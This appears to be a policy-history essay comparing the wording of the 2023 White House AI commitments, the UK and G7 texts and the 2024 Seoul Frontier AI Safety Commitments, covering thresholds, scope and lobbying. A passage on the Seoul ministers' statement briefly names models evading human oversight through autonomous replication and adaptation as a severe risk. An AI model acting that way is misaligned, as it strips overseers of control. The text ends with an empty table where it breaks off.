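Much of the pattern in these cuts looks mechanical, though there may also have been a policy behind them. The fifth, sixth and seventh White House headings each contain a comma followed by "including" and some details, and the Seoul drafters dropped everything from the comma on. Someone told to fit eight headings into one sentence might well have done this without any view on privacy or watermarks.

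Red-teaming is different because the drafters wrote new wording for it. The White House heading covered "misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns", with biology and cyber as examples. The Seoul version has only "severe and novel threats". Read strictly, that means threats that are both severe and new, which would exclude help with chemical weapons, a severe but old danger. The drafters presumably meant to include either kind. Even then, few people would think the phrase covers a biased hiring tool, and bias was one of the five things red-teamers were supposed to examine under the White House commitments.

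"Severe" is also the key adjective in the numbered paragraphs. The drafters added "frontier AI models and systems" to three of the eight items, and that phrase matches the terms defined at the end of the document. So whoever shortened the White House list was probably looking at the threshold paragraphs, or a later editor made the wording match.

The missing subjects did come up elsewhere at the summit. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces what the governments signed. The leaders promised to protect human rights and privacy, and ministers listed privacy among the principles for AI safety. Only the company text was confined to severe risks. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, one of the signatories, seems to have had a broader agenda in mind, since he welcomed the growing attention to disinformation and bias, neither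 of which the commitments mention.

### Did the drafters use the Hiroshima code?

Two of the changes in the list also appear in the Hiroshima code: "incentivize" for "incent", and "the world's greatest challenges" for "society's greatest challenges". One possible source for both is the revised version that the White House published in September 2023, but it still has "Incent" and "society's", so neither change started there. (The eight headings are identical in the July and September versions, which means the Seoul list can't show which of the two its drafters used.)

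The word "incentivize" in the Seoul text is worthless as evidence of its source. The White House text has "incent", business jargon that many editors would correct, and at least one law firm did. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (July 2023) describes the companies as promising to "incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities", the exact wording of the Seoul item ten months later. British or Korean officials need not have copied the firm's client alert to make the same change.

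The G7 also put "incentivize" in a different place. In the Hiroshima code, prizes "incentivize" the disclosure of weaknesses, while organisations should consider "facilitating" their discovery by outsiders. A Seoul drafter using the code would have had to move "incentivize" from disclosure to discovery.

"The world's greatest challenges" is slightly better evidence, since "society's" was not a mistake that needed correcting. But it is also a stock phrase in summit diplomacy. The G7 digital ministers used both versions in one statement in September 2023. At Seoul, the leaders used "the world's greatest challenges" in their declaration and the ministers did in theirs the next day, with climate change, global health and education among the examples. Those three closely match the examples in the G7 code. The phrase may have passed from the G7 into the summit documents, and from there into the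 company text. Or a drafter may have thought "society's" sounded odd in a promise by companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia.

The G7's other changes to the White House headings, such as extending the marking of AI content to text, are missing from the Seoul commitments. Someone working from the G7 code would probably have picked up at least one of them.

Two other phrases in the numbered paragraphs, "across the AI lifecycle" and "robust security controls", faintly echo the code, but both are short and ordinary.

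The two shared changes therefore don't show that the Seoul drafters used the code, though they certainly knew about it. *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the UK government press release that announced the commitments, describes them as building on "existing commitments such as the US Voluntary Commitments and the Hiroshima Code of Conduct". It lists the two earlier texts together, but the drafters took more than half of the list's wording from the US commitments and perhaps one phrase from the code.

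### From British thresholds to Seoul thresholds

The second layer resembles the section on responsible capability scaling in the Emerging Processes paper, although the press release doesn't mention that paper. The table lists the seven British practices beside the Seoul paragraphs.

| Subject | British practice, October 2023 | Seoul paragraph, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1. Before development and deployment, then throughout the life cycle as appropriate | I. Across the lifecycle, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training |
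| Thresholds | 2. Limits on the risk a company accepts, tied to observable results | II. Points at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated |
| Safeguards | 3. Specific safeguards promised for each threshold | III. How the company will choose safeguards that keep risks within thresholds |
| Stages of deployment | 4. Safeguards suited to each stage, from internal use to open release | None |
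| Stopping | 5. Preparations to pause if the agreed safeguards are missing | IV. No development or deployment if safeguards can't keep risks below thresholds |
| Improving the method | Part of 2 | V. Continued investment in assessment, thresholds and safeguards |
| Accountability | 7. Internal accountability and outside verification | VI. Internal accountability, with assigned roles and resources |
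| Openness | 6. Details for governments and other companies | VII and VIII. A public account, and an explanation of how outsiders are involved |

The first four Seoul paragraphs follow the British order, but that isn't strong evidence of borrowing. A company has to assess a risk before comparing it with a threshold, and it has to set a threshold before saying what happens when a risk reaches it. Anyone describing such a policy would use much the same order.

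The vocabulary is better evidence. In both texts, companies assess "residual" risk after applying "mitigations", and both contain the phrase "internal accountability and governance". But the drafters rewrote the British sentences, so the similarity is mostly in the ideas. Without the nearly identical definition of frontier AI in the two documents, it would be hard to show that the British paper was the source.

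Company policies are the obvious alternative source for the Seoul wording. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy before Bletchley, and OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later in 2023. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grouped these two with a Google document and summarized the Seoul text: "Basically the companies commit to make responsible scaling policies." The Seoul drafters may well have consulted several such policies. Their neutral term, "safety framework", could cover all three, whereas "responsible capability scaling" was close to the name of Anthropic's policy.

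Both explanations are probably partly right. The British paper had gathered ideas from companies and researchers, some companies had then put similar ideas into practice, and the British government was present when the Seoul text was written.

### How paragraphs I to IV work

Suppose a company plans a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Under paragraph I, it assesses the danger before releasing the model and, where appropriate, before and during training. It has to consider foreseeable misuse and how well the model's safeguards work. Under paragraph II, it has already set a threshold for this danger, explained how it chose that threshold, and described specific situations in which the risk would be intolerable. It also monitors how close the model is to the threshold.

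Paragraph III covers the safeguards the company might use, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, which the text calls "modifying system behaviours", and protecting the weights against theft. Under paragraph IV, the company goes ahead only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards could achieve that, it has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

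The British and Seoul texts describe different reasons for stopping. In the British paper, a company prepares to pause because the agreed safeguards are not yet in place, and it could resume once they were. The final sentence of Seoul's paragraph IV concerns a model that no available safeguards could make safe enough. That case seems rarer, and the phrase "in the extreme" suggests the drafters thought so too. The preceding sentence covers the more common problem of a safeguard that is possible but late, and there the company proceeds only if it judges the remaining risk to be low enough.

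The word "threshold" has an awkward double meaning in the Seoul text. In paragraph II, a threshold is the point at which a risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", which seems to mean the risk before safeguards. But paragraph IV seems to apply the same threshold to the risk that remains after safeguards, since it says the "residual" risk has to stay below it.

In the example above, a filter on the model's answers doesn't change what the underlying model can do. If the threshold is a capability, such as giving a beginner substantial help with a weapon, the company has crossed it however good the filter is. If the threshold is a level of remaining risk, a good filter brings the company back under it. A footnote allows both approaches by letting companies define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other factors.

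The UK Government's paper has the same confusion. Its thresholds are results that trigger extra safeguards, but it also warns that the safeguards may not be enough to bring a model "within a risk threshold". The Seoul drafters may have taken the confusion from this paper, but they could easily have made the same mistake independently, so it only slightly strengthens the case for a British source.

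### What is new in the Seoul paragraphs?

"Intolerable" is the most noticeable new word. The British drafters had written about risk that a company would accept, or that would be "unacceptable" for a release to create. British safety regulators have traditionally classed risks as intolerable, tolerable once reduced as far as reasonably practicable, or small enough to accept. The Emerging Processes paper had already borrowed the "reasonably practicable" standard, so "intolerable" may come from the same tradition, though no published document gives its source.

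The word accompanies a change in how thresholds work. The British thresholds form a series of steps, each with particular safeguards. The Seoul thresholds are closer to an upper limit, with risks to be kept below it. Beth Barnes of METR described the thresholds as "red lines", which fits an upper limit better than a series of steps. A company can still use steps in its own framework, but the Seoul text doesn't require them.

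The drafters also restricted the thresholds to "severe risks", a term they left undefined. The British examples had included fraud, but a company following the Seoul text could reasonably leave it out and concentrate on catastrophes.

The second new element is the role of home governments. The British paper recommended consulting "relevant government authorities" about thresholds, which could include an intergovernmental body. Under the Seoul text, thresholds should be set with input from "trusted actors", including, as appropriate, a company's home government, which a footnote defines as the government of the country where the company is headquartered. The thresholds should also fit the international agreements that this government has joined.

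The reason is probably that the signatories included Chinese and Emirati companies. Zhipu.ai would hardly have agreed to take advice on its thresholds from the US government, or OpenAI from the Chinese government. The definition avoids this problem by having each company consult its own government. But two companies with equally dangerous models could then consult different governments and disagree about what is intolerable. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, seems to have had something like this in mind when he said that thresholds needed to be "interoperable".

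The British government co-hosted the summit but was not the home government of any of the 16 companies, unless Google DeepMind counts separately from Google. South Korea was home to two of them, Naver and Samsung.

The third addition is the duty to publish. The Emerging Processes paper only suggested that companies consider publishing summaries of their risk assessments and making their thresholds public. At Seoul, each company committed to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Outsiders could then check whether each company had published one by that date.

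The Effective Altruism Forum post said that the best commitment would be to a specific policy, and the next best would be a promise to write some policy. It admitted that it is difficult to set commitments about the hard parts, which are where a company puts its thresholds and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The post also complained that people paid little attention to what the existing policies contained, so a company could publish a "basically meaningless" one and nobody might notice.

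Because the science was changing, the Seoul text also allowed companies to change their approach to all eight paragraphs if they publicly explained why. Anna Makanju of OpenAI specifically praised this flexibility.

### What happened to the fourth British practice?

The British practice with no counterpart at Seoul concerned stages of deployment, from internal use to the irreversible step of publishing a model's weights.

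The Seoul text refers only in general terms to "deployment contexts" and doesn't mention open release. Several signatories published the weights of their models. In the press release announcing the commitments, Nick Clegg called Meta's Llama 3 a "state-of-the-art open source model", and Najwa Aaraj said that the Technology Innovation Institute was committed to open-sourcing its language models. These companies had a reason to resist a passage on the dangers of open release, but there is no evidence that any did, and the drafters may have dropped the whole practice to save space.

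The Seoul text also left out internal use, which the British text had at least raised seven months earlier. The Effective Altruism Forum post regretted the omission, since much of the risk might come from a laboratory using its own AI to develop more AI.

### Nearly the same definition

The British definition of frontier AI has 25 words, and 24 of them reappear in the same order in the Seoul definition, including a run of 16. This is the best textual evidence that the second layer was based on a British text. The Seoul definition differs in only two places, with "models or systems" instead of "models" and "the most advanced models" instead of "today's most advanced models".

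Adding "systems" means the text also covers a product built around a model, including its filters and tools. This suits a text about safeguards, because many safeguards are in the product rather than the model.

The Seoul text may omit "today's" simply because the word would soon have looked dated. Taken literally, though, the omission changes the scope over time. A model that matched the best of October 2023 would always meet a standard fixed on that date. Under the Seoul wording, the standard rises whenever someone releases a better model, so a company that falls behind the leaders could argue that it no longer has any frontier AI for the commitments to cover.

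The British definition also applies to the practices taken from the White House list, because a footnote limits every reference to models or systems in the document to frontier ones. The red-teaming promise had applied to no model on the market in July 2023, but it now covered models that match the best without surpassing them, including ones already in use.

### What is known about the negotiation?

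There is little public record of the six and a half months between the summits. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*, written before the event, states that discussions would build on the Bletchley Declaration and wider agreements, "including commitments from developers on AI safety". So the hosts intended to return to the companies' commitments, but the page does not indicate that they planned a new text.

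The two host governments described the drafting differently. The British press release says that the UK and South Korea "secured" the commitments, the same verb the White House had used. Lee Jong Ho, the South Korean science minister, gave the companies the main role, saying that they had "established" the commitments "in collaboration with" the two governments. Neither description shows who wrote the first draft, and a minister has reason to credit companies with commitments he wants them to keep.

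The press release shows that the text circulated before publication. It quotes 22 people from outside the two governments, 13 of them speaking for signatories. Several commented on particular provisions, including the thresholds and the promise to halt, so they had evidently seen the commitments or a good summary. The quotes show that the hosts consulted widely at the end, but not whether anyone outside the governments changed the wording.

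At Bletchley, four major developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute this access. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary promises were enough given this, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

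The Seoul text does not repeat the testing promise. Under Paragraph I, companies should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", and the possible evaluators are independent third parties, home governments and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". For an American company, the British institute would most naturally belong to the last group, so its role would depend partly on the US government's approval. The dispute over access may explain this cautious wording. The wording may equally have come from referring to home governments, which the drafters had to do anyway because the companies came from rival countries.

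South Korea's influence on the wording is the hardest to identify. Its minister co-chaired the second day with Michelle Donelan, who had sent the UK request the previous September. The parts of the text with a known source come from American or British documents, and no phrase can be traced to a Korean one. This is weak evidence that Korea's role was small, since Korean officials could have shaped the choice of signatories or the references to home governments without leaving recognisable wording.

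### Governments adopt the threshold language

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU used the term "thresholds" the day after the companies did. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May, they planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which frontier AI risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". They hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit, which was also the companies' deadline for their frameworks.

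The ministers' statement and the company text must have come from closely connected drafters. The company footnote on thresholds lists capabilities, estimates of risk, "implemented safeguards", "deployment contexts" and "other relevant risk factors". The ministers' criteria for assessing risk include capabilities and then the same three quoted phrases in the same order, with a few additions in between. One of the additions, "foreseeable uses and misuses", is almost the same as a phrase in paragraph I.

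The ministers kept some of the detail about the dangers that the company text had lost. Their examples included models helping non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, and models evading human oversight, including through "autonomous replication and adaptation". The Emerging Processes paper uses the same phrase for a model that copies itself to other computers and runs there.

The ministers did not adopt "intolerable". In their statement, they called risks beyond the threshold "severe" and did not say that anyone must stop there. The leaders were cautious in a different way, promising continued support for putting the Hiroshima code into practice in a declaration where they only "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. All the G7 members had signed the declaration, and they evidently saw no need to choose between the governments' code and the companies' commitments.

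## Which officials, companies and researchers carried wording between forums?

Many of the same officials, companies and researchers worked on two or more of the four texts, and could have carried wording from one to the next. In the table below, a link is documented if an official record or a participant places the same person or group in both forums, reported if a journalist does, and inferred if it only fits their jobs and the dates. These grades describe the evidence for contact and don't show who wrote the wording. Someone could attend two negotiations without suggesting wording in either, and after 21 July 2023 anyone could copy the White House text from the internet.

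| Person or group | Connection | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| UK technology department | Fed into the G7 process and set up the Bletchley summit | Documented |
| Michelle Donelan, UK Technology Secretary | Sent the UK request and co-chaired the second day at Seoul | Documented |
| Jonathan Black, joint leader of the Bletchley preparations | Had been the UK's G7 sherpa, the official who prepares summits for a leader | Documented; work on the Hiroshima code inferred |
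| Ben Buchanan, White House adviser on AI | Worked with companies on the July text and perhaps on later texts | Documented for July; otherwise inferred |
| Gina Raimondo, US Commerce Secretary | Received the EU's note on a code in Luleå and spoke at Bletchley | Note reported; speech documented |
| Nathaniel Fick, US State Department | Argued the American case during the G7 talks and may have brought the July text to them | Talks reported; text inferred |
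| European Commission | Proposed a code in Luleå, then took part in the G7 talks | Documented |
| Japanese government | Discussed the July text with the White House, then chaired the G7 | Documented |
| The seven July companies | Signed in Washington, answered the UK and signed at Seoul | Documented |
| ARC Evals (now METR) | Had contact with Anthropic and the UK, and commented on the Seoul text | Documented |
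| Jade Leung, governance researcher | Moved from OpenAI to the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce | Move documented; any drafting inferred |

### British officials in two negotiations

Emran Mian, a director general in the UK's technology department, gave the clearest account of the same people working in two forums. He and Matt Clifford, who had led the summit preparations with Black, appeared before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee six days after Bletchley. When an MP asked how the department would avoid duplicating the G7's work, Mian replied that the "same civil servants and Ministers" had fed into the G7 process and set up the summit (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

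Mian's account makes it less surprising that the same five words on training data appeared in British and G7 documents within a few weeks, though it doesn't show which came first. He was answering a question about duplication, so he had a reason to emphasise coordination, but he was also well placed to know who had done the work. Although he was describing the summit as a whole, the same department produced the UK request and the Emerging Processes paper while preparing for it, so the same officials probably handled those too.

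Clifford told the MPs that the British team had been in contact with the White House and the US Commerce Department weekly, then daily, before the summit, and had also spent a lot of time with the European Commission. He saw a "very similar vocabulary" for risks in President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. He presented this as a sign that the two governments agreed, but regular conversations between their officials could also have produced it.

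Black's career is weaker evidence of a link between forums. *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations*, published by the UK government on 10 August 2023, calls him a "former" G7 sherpa. The Aspen Security Forum's speaker biography, *Jonathan Black*, lists the same posts without dates. He may have left before the Hiroshima process began in May, and had certainly left before the ministers published their ten principles in September. He would have known how the G7 writes its texts, but any role in writing the principles is an inference.

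Clifford left government two days after the hearing, and Mian said the department had not decided who would lead its work on the next summits. Donelan is therefore the only named British official with a documented role in both the UK request and the Seoul summit. Ministers seldom draft such texts themselves, so the department's permanent staff are more likely to have brought the British definition of frontier AI to Seoul, but Mian didn't name any of them.

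### The American, European and Japanese links

Ben Buchanan became President Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023, a month before the White House commitments. In an interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), he said that after the chief executives' visit in May, the White House "worked with them on those commitments", and the companies "came back in July" with the result. Buchanan was an insider, but his account is equally consistent with the companies drafting the text and officials editing it, or the reverse.

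Buchanan added that the idea of transparency reports, also called model cards, had come from civil society. The sixth commitment may therefore have a longer history than its resemblance to company system cards suggests.

The president's AI adviser was vaguer about the later texts. He said of the summits that "we've been involved in all of them", where "we" seems to mean the administration. He also said that Seoul had built on Bletchley with "responsible scaling policies and the like". The Seoul text calls these documents safety frameworks, but a month after the summit he was still using Anthropic's name for them, which shows that the company's term had spread to officials.

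Someone also had to take the July text from the White House to the G7 talks, where the State Department was active. Fick is an obvious candidate, since he later told senators how heavily the code drew on the commitments, but he didn't say who had taken the text there. His department was promoting international work on AI at the time. Three days after the White House announcement, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Raimondo published a joint article, *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*. Akin Gump's *Secretaries Blinken and Raimondo Call for Multilateral Cooperation on Addressing AI* (2023) notes that they named the EU-US council, the British summit and the United Nations as places to pursue that work.

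Elizabeth Kelly, who worked on Biden's executive order and later led the US AI Safety Institute, may also have carried wording between forums. Buchanan described her as a key contact in the administration's talks with the EU. But those talks were about the AI Act, so they are only weak evidence that she worked on the G7 code.

The European Commission represented Europe throughout, but the politician leading its work changed. The Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology council* (2023) lists Margrethe Vestager alongside Blinken at the Luleå panel on large AI models. By the Kyoto meeting in October, Věra Jourová was speaking for the Commission on digital policy. Staff who served both women could have provided continuity, but that is an inference.

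Japanese officials may have seen American wording while organising the G7 talks, because Japan was one of the governments the White House consulted about the July commitments.

### The "White House seven"

Clifford told the MPs that his team called the seven companies from July the "White House seven" and had invited all of them to the summit's second day, along with two others. These were Mistral, a new French company that he considered an important voice for open-source AI, and Elon Musk's company, which Clifford called X, though he presumably meant xAI. All nine agreed to let governments test their next models before release. The later dispute over access concerned four of them. All nine were also among the first 16 companies to sign at Seoul.

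The White House had therefore strongly influenced which companies the British would consult. Companies on the list could comment on the next text and already knew the wording of the last one.

Some executives also appeared repeatedly. Yao identified the seven who attended the White House ceremony, including Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection, Kent Walker of Google and Adam Selipsky of Amazon's cloud business. Of the other four, Dario Amodei and Brad Smith had also been in Luleå, and the British government quoted Nick Clegg when it announced the Seoul commitments. But company lawyers and policy staff, who don't usually appear in such photographs, are the most likely to argue over exact wording and exceptions.

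Inflection AI linked several of the forums in a short post published the day the G7's Hiroshima code came out. The post mentioned the company's White House pledge, its planned attendance at Bletchley and its report for the summit on its own safety work. It said the G7 code would make the existing commitments apply "not just in the US but globally", and it listed all eleven actions. Inflection also wrote that it supported the code alongside "a group of leading AI companies". Because it could describe the other companies' position on publication day, Inflection had probably discussed the text with them beforehand, although it may have just read other statements that morning.

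Microsoft and Google DeepMind also tied the British questions to their July promises in their answers to the UK. These answers are good evidence that company staff read each new text with the previous one in mind, but they don't show that the companies wrote any of the texts.

### What did the Frontier Model Forum do?

In the second White House commitment, seven companies promised to "establish or join" a forum for developing shared safety standards and best practices. Five days later, on 26 July 2023, four of them (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for that purpose. They had almost certainly begun planning it before they signed, so the commitment seems to describe something they already intended to do.

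Amazon, Inflection and Meta had made the same promise but were not founders of the Frontier Model Forum. A legal commentator whose article was reposted on Malware News called Inflection's absence "concerning" and also criticised Amazon's. But the commitment set no deadline, and companies could join an existing forum or set up another.

The Forum didn't yet exist when the White House commitments were written, so it can't have been the original source of their wording, though it could have helped to spread it. Its founders reused some of the wording at once. One of the Forum's stated aims was to support applications that help meet "society's greatest challenges", with the same examples as the eighth commitment. The founders may have copied the text they had just signed, or both documents may have taken the passage from a company draft, which would mean that a company had written part of the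 White House commitments. The dates fit either explanation.

After July, the Forum gave four of the companies a regular place to agree on what counted as good practice. If they prepared joint comments for the British or the G7, the Forum would have been a natural place to do it, though this is an inference from its purpose.

### Researchers between companies and governments

In June 2023 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had one full-time frontier AI researcher, with three years of experience. By 30 October the team had 150 years of experience between them. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's new Frontier AI Taskforce, gave both figures in the department's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). The department therefore began its summit preparations with very little technical knowledge of its own and gained most of it during them.

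Jade Leung joined the Taskforce from OpenAI, where she had worked on frontier AI regulation, international governance and safety protocols for future systems. The Taskforce recruited her between early September and the end of October, when the government also published its Emerging Processes paper. Her expertise was close to the paper's subject, and the Taskforce worked with the summit team in the same department. But Hogarth didn't say that she had contributed to the paper, and he described the Taskforce mainly as a research group that would test models.

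The Taskforce also had 11 partner organisations, including ARC Evals and the RAND Corporation. ARC Evals is the most likely link among researchers, because its parent body, the Alignment Research Center, also had contact with Anthropic and with the drafters of the Emerging Processes paper. Beth Barnes of METR commented on the Seoul commitments when the governments announced them.

The phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" appears in both the Emerging Processes paper and the Seoul ministers' statement, and it fits this route too. ARC Evals was already using it in the summer of 2023. A short technical term can spread through a small field without any one person carrying it, but the term and the contacts both support this route, and we have less evidence than that for most of the people in the table.

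The role of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, is less clear. The government thanked it in the Emerging Processes paper, so its contribution to that text is documented. But it was not one of the Taskforce's 11 partners, and none of the shared phrases can be traced to it in particular. It may have influenced the ideas more than the wording, as policy researchers often do.

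### Did the companies write their own rules?

The critics' argument begins with the shortage of expertise in government. Officials who can't judge a technical claim have to ask someone who can, and in 2023 many of those people worked for the companies or had recently done so. If a company said that a safeguard was impractical, a department with one specialist could hardly check, even though the company had an interest in the answer. The same companies were present each time, so an exception that suited them in July 2023 could survive in later texts because nobody there objected.

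Marc Rotenberg, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected to the process even before the White House deal. Wallace reported on the plan for an EU-US code in *US, allies prep voluntary AI code of conduct, Blinken says*. Rotenberg told Fox News that such matters belonged in democratic institutions and not in a "side agreement at a trade meeting between governments and industry". He was objecting to who had agreed the text, so better wording would not answer his complaint.

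Officials replied that they needed the companies' knowledge. Buchanan pointed out that the private sector had invented modern AI, whereas nuclear and space technology had much stronger roots in government. Mian accepted that companies shouldn't be "marking their own homework", and said this was why the government was hiring people who could test models independently. He saw hiring from OpenAI as a way to reduce the government's dependence on the companies, though to a critic it looks like company influence.

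Officials also added duties that the companies had not offered in July. British officials asked about training data and wanted developers to report to governments before training a model. At Bletchley, the companies agreed to government testing. In the US, according to Buchanan, Biden's executive order used the Defense Production Act, a wartime law, to make companies hand over much more detailed safety results than they had promised to publish.

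Responsible capability scaling complicates the reply because it was so close to Anthropic's own policy. It described what Anthropic already did but meant extra work for most of its competitors. A government can impose something new on five rival companies by adopting the policy of a sixth.

Clifford rejected the charge of "regulatory capture" when he spoke to the MPs. He argued that companies building unusually powerful models should face unusual scrutiny, and that it was falling on seven very large corporations. Katherine Fletcher, one of the MPs, worried that expensive safety checks would leave only big developers able to compete. Clifford agreed that this would be a "huge risk" if regulators demanded such checks from small firms. He wanted those who build the models to be responsible for proving them safe, so that small businesses could use them without having to do so.

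That is a good answer for small firms that build products on other people's models, the kind of start-ups Clifford's investment company supports. It is less useful to a small firm that wants to train a powerful model itself. Clifford thought such firms hardly existed, because training cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Mistral, the newcomer he had invited, had already raised a lot of money.

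Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS took a middle position, calling the July commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Legislators would then have a say, which should satisfy part of Rotenberg's objection. But a law can take wording from a voluntary text, as the EU's AI Act did with the list of dangers. Whoever wrote the first list therefore also influenced the law, even though a parliament voted on it.

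### A joint edit in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. Companies would give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before its release. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits. All three had signed the White House commitments in 2023. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) cites a Politico report that dated the edits to late July.

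Reporters learned of one of the requests, in which the companies asked to continue A/B testing, which compares two versions of a system, without government interference while they developed a model. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), also relying on Politico, reported that the White House accepted this. The press accounts of July 2023 include no comparable report, so the origin of an exception like the one for default voices remains a guess.

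The accounts don't agree completely. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies had not seen the details, probably of the finished version, before a meeting on 4 August. A White House official told Axios, in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three.

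In 2023 the public could read the finished text, but not the drafts or the companies' comments. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the government still hadn't published the 2026 framework in September. The public had learned of a comment on it, but without the text, outsiders couldn't tell whether the concession on A/B testing was a technicality or a large gap.

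The secrecy drew sharper criticism than the 2023 White House commitments had. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". In the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim warned that the public wouldn't know if companies were building or testing harmful capabilities. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that big companies received. In 2023, newcomers could read the promises their larger rivals had made, and eight more companies signed a revised version within two months.

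The 2026 episode shows that leading developers can agree on joint edits and that a White House may accept them. This makes a similar exchange in 2023 more plausible, especially for the qualifiers that appeared in the September version. But the 2026 episode involved a different administration, and the companies had three more years' experience of negotiating such texts.

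## Did the promises become stronger or weaker as the wording moved?

Two texts can share a long phrase about test results and still require very different things. A company that says it "will" publish its results breaks its word if it keeps them secret, but one that is only "encouraged" to publish them, where appropriate, can keep them secret without clearly breaking a promise. How much a text requires depends on who has to act, how firm the verb is, which models are covered and how many qualifiers surround the promise.

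### Verbs, addressees, scope and qualifiers

| | White House, July 2023 | UK paper, October 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Seven companies that signed | A few leading developers; no signatures | Any organisation developing advanced AI; no signatures | 16 companies that agreed to the text |
| Main verbs | "commit", "agree", "will" | Instructions such as "share", offered as a menu | "should", "are encouraged to" | "undertake" and "will"; "affirm" for the eight older practices |
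| Models covered | More powerful than any then released | Match or exceed the best of the day | "the most advanced AI systems", with no test | Match or exceed the most advanced |
| "As appropriate" and variants | 2 | About 10 | 16 | 4 |
| The same, per 1,000 words | About 2 | Fewer than 1 | About 7 | About 4 |

The last two rows count every "appropriate" that follows "as", "where" or "when", even with other words in between, as in "where possible and appropriate". They leave out ordinary uses such as "appropriate measures". The British figure is approximate because the paper repeats one heading in slightly different forms.

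The fairest comparison is between July 2023 and Seoul, because companies agreed to both texts. The verbs weakened in the British and G7 texts of October 2023 and became stronger again at Seoul. But governments wrote the October texts, and a government can only advise a company, not make a promise on its behalf. The companies that had signed in Washington still had their July promises to keep.

The British paper sounds firmer than it was because much of it is in the imperative, which is stronger wording than "should". The UK Government offered it only as a "potential menu", mandated no combination of policies and left companies to judge which practices applied to them. It also warned that some of the practices might prove infeasible or undesirable.

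In the Hiroshima code, the G7 governments "call on" organisations to act, and set out what they "should" do or "are encouraged" to do, though the text has a few leftover uses of "commit". The only "must" applies to states, which have to obey human rights law.

The White House text has firmer verbs, but not everywhere. In six of the eight commitments, the explanation begins with companies understanding, recognising or acknowledging something before they promise anything. Some of the promises are also vague. "Commit to publish reports" names a specific act, but "commit to supporting initiatives" could cover almost anything.

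At Seoul, the companies "undertake" to develop frontier AI responsibly and to publish a safety framework, and the words "They will" introduce the numbered paragraphs. They only "affirm their commitment to implement" the eight older practices. That is still a promise, with a firm verb in "implement", but you can only affirm a commitment you already have, and seven of the 16 companies had not signed in Washington.

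The biggest difference between July and Seoul is that at Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. The July text contains no promise to stop developing or withhold any model. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that companies had not explained how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. Under the July text, a company could have found a serious danger, reported it as far as was responsible, and released the model anyway without breaking its word.

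### Where the qualifiers fall

"As appropriate" usually leaves the decision to the developer, so a text that uses it often is easy to comply with. By this measure, the Hiroshima code is the weakest of the four texts. The British paper uses the phrase at the lowest rate, but only because a passage in its introduction makes the whole paper optional.

The effect of "as appropriate" also depends on what it qualifies. In the July 2023 commitments, it qualified two promises, one to engage with governments, civil society and academics, and the other to work with other companies and standards bodies. Neither use excused a company from testing its models or protecting their weights.

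The G7 code often asks organisations to act only if it is appropriate to do so. They should share safety information "as appropriate", disclose their privacy policies "where appropriate", and give attention to the listed dangers "as appropriate".

The Seoul commitments use the phrase "as appropriate" four times, and three of those uses concern outsiders. Companies should, as appropriate, consider the results of evaluations, take advice on thresholds from their home governments and share confidential details with trusted actors. The fourth use lets companies decide whether to assess a model's risks before and during training as well as before release. The list of eight practices and the promise to stop don't include the phrase.

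The count misses other ways out of a commitment, though, such as July's exemption for the default voices of AI assistants. In paragraph VIII of the UK Government's Seoul text, companies promise to explain "how, if at all," outsiders are involved in assessing risks. A company could keep that promise by saying that none are.

### Which models did the promises reach?

Five of the eight July commitments apply only to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope". They cover red-teaming, model weights, rewards for finding flaws, marking AI-generated content and public reports. The other three, on information sharing, research and society's greatest challenges, don't have this limit.

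Suppose everyone agreed on a single score for how powerful a model is. The leading company's best released model scores 100, and another company's best scores 80. The table shows which new models each definition would cover if "current" means the day of release.

| New model | July 2023 | September 2023 | Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
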